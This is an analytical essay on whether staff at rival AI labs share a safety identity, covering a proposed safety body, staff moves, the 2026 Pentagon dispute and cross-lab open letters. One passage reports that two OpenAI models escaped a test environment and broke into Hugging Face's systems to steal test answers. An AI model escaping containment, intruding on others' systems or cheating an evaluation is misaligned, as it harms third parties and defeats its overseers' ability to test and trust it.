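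Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. In June testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under existing antitrust and export control law. Companies may want written guidance even if they believe that cooperation is legal.

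Legal uncertainty could also affect how employees of rival labs see each other. If lawyers have to approve every conversation, engineers will have fewer chances to talk informally and become friends. Clearer rules would let them speak more freely about permitted subjects, though they would still have competitive reasons to be careful.

### How the boundary could move outward

If people favor whoever they count as "we", a successful SAFA might lead employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to judge one another more kindly but everyone else more harshly.

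As a hypothetical example, suppose informed outsiders rate labs A, B and C 5 out of 7 each. Lab A's staff at first rate their own lab 6 and the other two 4. After A and B start a safety body without C, lab A's staff rate both A and B 6 but rate C 3.

| Lab A's excess gap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with lab B | 2 | 0 |
| Compared with lab C | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 |

The favoritism has fallen on average, but lab C faces more of it than before. Researchers who asked only about labs A and B would miss this increase and record a complete success, so they would need to include at least one company outside the new group.

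No published survey shows that this has happened at AI labs. The closest public evidence is how industry leaders and lawmakers define common threats. Meserole warned Congress that foreign rivals could copy American models through distillation, and the Banks–Schiff proposal treats theft by Chinese companies as a danger shared by American labs. A common opponent could help competitors feel like one group, as a supposed rival team may have done in the winter survival experiment.

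Excluding a company does not by itself show that insiders are biased against it. The warning about copying may be justified. Favoritism would begin if employees used it to dismiss everything Chinese labs do, for example by ignoring a sound safety paper from DeepSeek. A low rating of xAI may just reflect its poor grade in the *AI Safety Index*.

SAFA's proposed boundary could still mislead people, because it depends on how capable a company's models are and not on how carefully the company behaves. Staff at the founding labs may forget this and assume that a company outside the body has failed to meet the body's safety standard.

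Overlapping memberships may weaken the effect. Meta shares threat information with the three labs through the Forum and signed the White House accord with them, so an Anthropic employee would still deal with Meta as a partner in some settings even if SAFA excluded the company. The boundary would probably matter more if the same three companies formed the core of every arrangement.

### Fears of a barrier to entry

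李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected in the first round of evaluations. SAFA could still cover their models later if the models became capable enough to reach a threshold that SAFA would set. SAFA had also not settled its membership rules, so a company left out of the first evaluations might still become a member.

Exclusion could save a company money at first. But companies that join later may have to follow rules they did not help write, and some people in the industry fear that these rules will make it harder for open developers to compete. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $20 million for each major model (an invented figure). That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $10 billion, but 40 percent for one that makes $50 million. A threshold would exempt the smaller company until its model was good enough to compete with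 the larger company's, and then it would face the full cost.

Open developers also can't see most of what people do with their models, because people can download the models and run them on their own computers. An incident-reporting rule designed for closed models might therefore require information that an open developer doesn't have.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with these labs, so Gomez has a commercial reason to oppose rules that favor them, and the labs have an equally strong reason to support such rules. Neither motive shows whether the rules are necessary.

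Lehane responded to concerns about coordination by saying that companies do better to work together on safety, as other industries have done. Another defense of the reported threshold is that the most capable models could do the most harm, and smaller developers would not have to pay for tests they don't need. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, which it has not named. A company that receives a warning would still have less influence than one that helps write the rules.

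These replies are more convincing on the charge that the labs want to keep everything to themselves than on the question of who decides. The founders could address that question by giving open developers and independent researchers a vote on the threshold and the first set of standards. This would probably slow the work, and the larger group might settle for weaker rules, as the oil industry's lobbying group reportedly did.

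### When a new body takes the place of action

According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum offered a different criticism, that such organizations do not necessarily solve the problem and that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new one in response to public concern. The Forum already works on good practices for the industry, so SAFA's founders need to explain what a second organization would do better.

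Their best answer is that SAFA would have a larger role in testing and auditing. The Forum helps companies learn from each other, while SAFA is supposed to help outsiders check the companies' work. But Stan reported in September that SAFA's enforcement powers were still undefined. If a lab could release a model that failed a test without consequence, SAFA would look more like the chemical industry's program, which improved its members' reputation more than their conduct.

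Meserole had advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, arguing that this would be faster than building new institutions. This advice did not cover auditing, so it is not a direct argument against SAFA. But trust takes time, and the Forum needed about a year to define what its members could share.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argues that self-regulation can work in AI but needs cooperation from the government and other major stakeholders. Its author, Vinh Nguyen, is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency.

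Observers should be able to tell fairly quickly whether SAFA leads to action or replaces it. Signs of action would include published audit results, a release delayed after a failed test, or a penalty for a founding member.

### The divide between safety and ethics researchers

A shared safety identity can also leave out people who work on AI's harms but don't call their work "safety". AI safety researchers often study deceptive models, loss of control and catastrophic misuse, while AI ethics researchers usually focus on harms such as discrimination, unfair labor practices and the effects of biased data. Many problems concern both groups, including how to test a model and who should be responsible when it causes harm.

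In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics by analyzing 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that roughly 5 percent of papers provided more than 85 percent of the links between the two.

The 80 percent figure needs a baseline, because some separation would occur even if researchers chose their co-authors without regard to field. If a fraction p of researchers worked on safety and the rest on ethics, random pairs would belong to the same field with this frequency:

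same-field share = p² + (1 − p)²

If the two fields had equal numbers of researchers, random pairing would put 50 percent of pairs within the same field, so 80 percent would show strong separation. If 90 percent of researchers worked in one field, random pairing alone would give 82 percent. The small number of papers connecting the fields is therefore important evidence, since it suggests that contact between them could shrink sharply if a few people moved on to other work.

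This separation isn't necessarily a sign of hostility, since researchers usually write papers with people who share their methods and questions. But it means that safety researchers may seldom hear ethics researchers' objections early enough to change a project. A standards body that drew its experts only from the safety field could overlook harms that ethics researchers study.

The study can't show whether researchers favor their own company. It sorted collaborations by field, so a paper about deceptive models by OpenAI and Anthropic employees would count as a collaboration within safety, even though its authors work for competitors. Lab employees could work with people at other labs all the time and still have almost no contact with ethics researchers.

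Researchers could test whether people at different companies work apart by comparing the number of cross-company papers with the number expected by chance. They would have to account for secrecy rules and office locations, which can lead people to write with their own colleagues even when they think highly of their rivals. They would also need to ask the authors what they thought of the other companies.

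## Staff movement and letters signed across AI labs

Many researchers at rival labs know each other because they once worked together. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI with Sam Altman, who runs it, before Amodei left to start Anthropic, which he now runs. Someone who changes labs learns far more about both companies than a visitor on a joint project could, but may have left the first because of a quarrel.

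### How often staff change labs

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) uses software that tracks more than 650 million professionals and 80 million organizations. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For engineers at Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI.

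Such ratios can exaggerate how much staff prefer one lab. Suppose lab A has 4,000 engineers, lab B has 1,000, and 2 percent of each lab's engineers move to the other in a year. Lab B gains 80 people and loses 20, a ratio of 4 to 1, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch. If SignalFire compared numbers of moves, the companies' difference in size explains part of its result. But size alone would produce a ratio of 8 to 1 only if OpenAI had eight times as many engineers as Anthropic, which it did not.

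The figures are also more than a year old, and SignalFire (2026) did not update them in its next report. It left out Meta's AI staff because LinkedIn does not list them separately from other Meta employees, so this kind of data can miss moves to one of the most active recruiters.

In 2026, the best-known departures were from Google DeepMind. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind most language models, left for OpenAI in June. Two days later, the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced a move to Anthropic. In August, three current and two former DeepMind employees told Fortune (2026) that people were leaving because of large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Someone who moves for these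 reasons may have no strong opinion about either lab's safety record.

### Leaving with respect or in protest

Safety researchers more often give safety-related reasons, but those reasons vary. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. In public posts, Leike accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, made the same move three months later to focus on alignment research. Schulman said that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research and that he did not leave for lack of support.

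A researcher who leaves as Schulman did could make staff at both labs fairer to each other. New colleagues can ask someone they trust how the old lab makes decisions, and old colleagues have a friend at the rival. A researcher who leaves in protest also brings inside knowledge, but with a grievance. New colleagues may find this account more convincing than any rumor, and it may be accurate.

Moves can also widen the gap between labs through sorting, when people move to the lab they already prefer. In an invented example, eight of lab A's ten safety researchers rate lab A two points above lab B, and the other two rate lab B two points above lab A. The average preference for lab A is (8 × 2 − 2 × 2) ÷ 10 = 1.2 points. At lab B, ten researchers each prefer their own lab by one point. If lab A's two dissenters move to lab B, the average preference for one's own lab rises from 1.2 to 2 points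 at lab A and from 1 to (10 × 1 + 2 × 2) ÷ 12 ≈ 1.2 points at lab B, although nobody has changed their mind. Lab A also loses the two researchers most likely to defend lab B.

Outsiders may also discount what people who switch labs say. Goldman reported that when former OpenAI employees signed a public letter opposing the company's plans to restructure, the group behind the letter pointed out that none of them worked at Anthropic. The group presumably expected readers to suspect a competitor's employees of bias.

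### Which ties survive a move

Research on other industries suggests that people continue to influence a company after they leave it. In *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, Rafael Corredoira and Lori Rosenkopf (2010) studied patents in the semiconductor industry. Earlier work had shown that companies learn from the people they hire, and this study found that they also learn through those who leave. After an employee moved from one firm to another, the first firm became more likely to cite the second firm's patents. The effect was stronger when the two firms were far apart, probably because engineers at neighboring firms already have other ways to hear about each other's work.

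In *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2006), Ajay Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and John McHale studied inventors who had moved to a different city. People in the old city used the inventors' later work about 50 percent more than they would have if the inventors had never lived there. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to personal relationships that outlast the move.

OpenAI's researchers probably still follow what Leike and Schulman publish. A move between two San Francisco companies may add few new connections, since their employees already share friends and attend the same events. A move between San Francisco and London, where DeepMind has its headquarters, could add more.

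However, people can cite a piece of work without respecting the company behind it. A firm may study a rival's patents closely because it sees the rival as a threat. Neither study separated friendly departures from bitter ones. The research supports the idea that working ties survive a move, but it can't show that those ties make anyone a fairer judge.

### The Pentagon dispute of February and March 2026

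In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a revised contract for military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. The Pentagon was also talking to Google and OpenAI, and xAI had already accepted its terms.

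On Thursday, February 26, after Amodei refused to give way, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses. They also accused the government of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in.

The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google at first. The total soon passed 450, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The organizers, who said they had no connection to any AI company, had verified that every signer was a current employee. About half the signers withheld their names from the public. Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI by February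 28.

Altman seemed to agree with the signers. He told OpenAI's staff in a memo on Thursday evening that the company had the same two limits and that the dispute now concerned the whole industry, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. But he also wanted a deal with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's talks then collapsed. The administration canceled its contracts with Anthropic and applied the label, and within hours OpenAI had its own Pentagon deal. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the two companies' leaders then attacked each other. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and accused Altman of lying. Altman said it was bad for society when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked whoever was in power, an apparent reference to Anthropic. He also criticized the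 government's treatment of Anthropic and later admitted that the timing of OpenAI's deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. On March 9, Anthropic sued the government, and 37 employees of Google and OpenAI supported the company with an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court. The best known was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. According to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*, they argued that Anthropic's two limits were justified and that the government had used its power arbitrarily in a way that would harm the whole industry. By then, nearly 900 people had signed the open letter.

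### Whether the signers shared an identity

These employees publicly supported a competitor while their leaders were insulting each other. The OpenAI employees among them signed the brief after their company had won military work that Anthropic had lost. Simple loyalty to an employer can't explain that. They may have seen Anthropic's researchers as fellow members of a community devoted to safe AI.

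But they may have been responding to a common threat. If the government could punish Anthropic for refusing a contract, it could do the same to Google or OpenAI. The brief's warning about harm to the industry fits this explanation, as does Altman's memo. Shared danger also brought the nuclear utilities together after Three Mile Island, which their shared profession had not been enough to do before the accident.

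Agreement on the two limits explains even more of what happened. More than 100 of Google's AI employees sent Dean a separate letter asking Google to adopt the same limits. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of Google's AI researchers urged chief executive Sundar Pichai in April to refuse such work. Google made a deal with the Pentagon that month anyway, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several employees publicly said they had resigned over it. These protests were about what Google would do, and employees could have joined them without caring what happened to Anthropic.

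Google employees also opposed military work before this rivalry began. In 2018, employee protests contributed to Google's decision not to renew its part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyze aerial surveillance images. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* describes similar letters in 2026 from workers at Amazon and Microsoft. Many of the objectors therefore belonged to a wider movement of technology workers, not specifically to a community of AI safety researchers.

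The signers were also a small, self-selected group. They may have been the employees who already admired Anthropic or cared least about their employer's approval. But people who stayed silent did not necessarily disagree. Difficulty organizing may explain some of the silence. In a May article, a former employee or organizer told Fortune (2026) that Google had made organizing harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protests.

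### A letter that the companies supported

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. On July 28, employees of several labs published a larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a campaigner who found such agreement striking in an industry with "many bitter rivalries". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter.

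*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Andrew Trask's calculation of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening. Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn. The table uses the same headcounts for the February letter, although they date from five months after it.

| Letter | Company | Signers | Headcount | Share |
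|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 28 | Google | 573 | 10,219 | 5.6% at most |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 28 | OpenAI | 93 | 10,473 | 0.9% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 28 | Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 28 | OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 28 | Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% at most |

Google's shares are upper limits because the headcount appears to cover only DeepMind, while employees across Google could sign. As a share of the roughly 190,000 people at Google's parent company, the figures fall to 0.3 and 0.1 percent. OpenAI was probably smaller in February than in July, so its true share then was somewhat higher than 0.9 percent.

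Between the two letters, the number of signers from Google fell by almost two-thirds, while the number from OpenAI nearly quadrupled. If people had signed mainly out of general loyalty to the safety community, the numbers at the two companies should have moved in the same direction. The subject of each letter and each employer's position seem to have mattered more. Google had a tradition of protest against military work. The February letter concerned a contract that OpenAI wanted, whereas the company endorsed the July letter and senior executives there signed it.

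Anthropic's high share is also ambiguous. Its employees may care more about safety, but they were also signing a statement that their chief executive had signed and their company supported. Loyalty to the employer and loyalty to the field were both reasons to sign, so we can't tell from the letter which one motivated them. The February letter seems to have been riskier to sign, since about half of its early signers withheld their names, compared with 267 of 1,134, or 24 percent, in July, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*.

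Some people seem to have a lasting commitment that crosses company lines. Gizmodo named seven of the 37 people behind the March brief, and at least four of them (Grant Birkinbine, Leo Gao and Zach Parent of OpenAI, and Ian McKenzie of Google) also signed in July. If they had been no more likely to sign than their colleagues, the expected number would have been about 0.2. The two documents covered very different subjects, so agreement on surveillance and weapons can't explain why the same people signed both. A small group may therefore have a shared identity even if most employees do not.

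Seventy signers added comments in July, and it is also encouraging that some of them blamed competition in general rather than a particular rival. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company" was contributing to the race. Jeff Klingner, also of Google, argued that coordination would become possible once people at every lab knew that the others wanted to slow down too. An employee who learns that people at rival labs want to slow down has less reason to blame the race on a rival's recklessness alone.

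Other comments extended the question from labs to countries. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and saw an arms race with China as the much larger danger. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China on safety. The Decoder noted that the signers did not agree with one another, and thezvi praised the letter's wording for letting people with different views sign. Such wording attracts more signatures but makes each one weaker evidence of what the signer believes.

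The companies did not act together on every subject. Willison noted that earlier that summer Anthropic had not signed a letter about open-weights models, which anyone can download, but had published its own position three days later.

### Resignations and accusations in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported his warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reported that Robinson called the company's culture "broken" and that OpenAI said that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

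Coxon's loyalty to safety did not depend on the employer. Someone who judges both labs harshly may be right or too harsh, but is not excusing their own side, as people usually do. Robinson criticized one employer, the one Robinson knew best, so we can't tell from that criticism what Robinson thought of Anthropic or Google.

On October 8, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging safety-minded employees to quit the leading labs. His appeal places loyalty to safety above loyalty to any employer, and it does not favor one lab over another. But if many people followed it, the labs could lose the employees most willing to criticize them. As in the invented example of sorting, the remaining staff would be more partisan on average even if none of them changed their views. People who left might still improve the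 labs' behavior by speaking freely or by making it harder for the labs to hire, so this drawback does not settle whether Bengio is right.

The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) described a November statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build such AI first. The organizers also criticized Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitments to pause on its own. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to the newsletter issue *AISN #86* (2026).

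The statement does not contradict the *AI Safety Index*, in which Anthropic had the highest grade of nine companies in July, because a company can be safer than its competitors and still not be safe. But people at rival labs could easily take a statement about one company as a comparison and conclude that their own employer is better. Anthropic employees who feel under attack might become more defensive, since the link between loyalty and bias is strongest when a group feels threatened. Nobody appears to have measured either reaction.

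The statement's best-known signers, including Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, are academics, so it would also be a mistake to treat it as a revolt by lab employees. Other signers were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and so may have objected to Anthropic for different reasons. Like the February letter to the Pentagon's suppliers, the statement united people who agreed about one company's conduct but not necessarily about much else.

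Anthropic then went public before OpenAI did. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo expected many of its employees to become millionaires. Employees who still hold shares have a financial reason to defend the company's reputation, while those who sell enough can afford to resign and criticize it. The listing could therefore lead more critics to leave, making the remaining staff more loyal on average.

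### What a survey of staff would need to ask

No well-known survey has asked employees at several labs how strongly they identify with their employer and with the wider field of AI safety. Signed letters are a poor substitute because they list only people who agree with a particular text and are willing to sign it. An employee who admires rival labs but dislikes petitions may not sign, and one who does sign may still think only their own lab can be trusted.

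A survey could measure the two loyalties separately, since research on other professions suggests that they often grow together. It would need to guarantee anonymity, because many people hid their names in February, and to reach employees who never sign letters. It would also have to question people before and after they change labs, to distinguish sorting from the influence of a new employer. If someone's rating of their old lab falls only after they move, the new employer probably influenced it, though the old lab may also have become worse.
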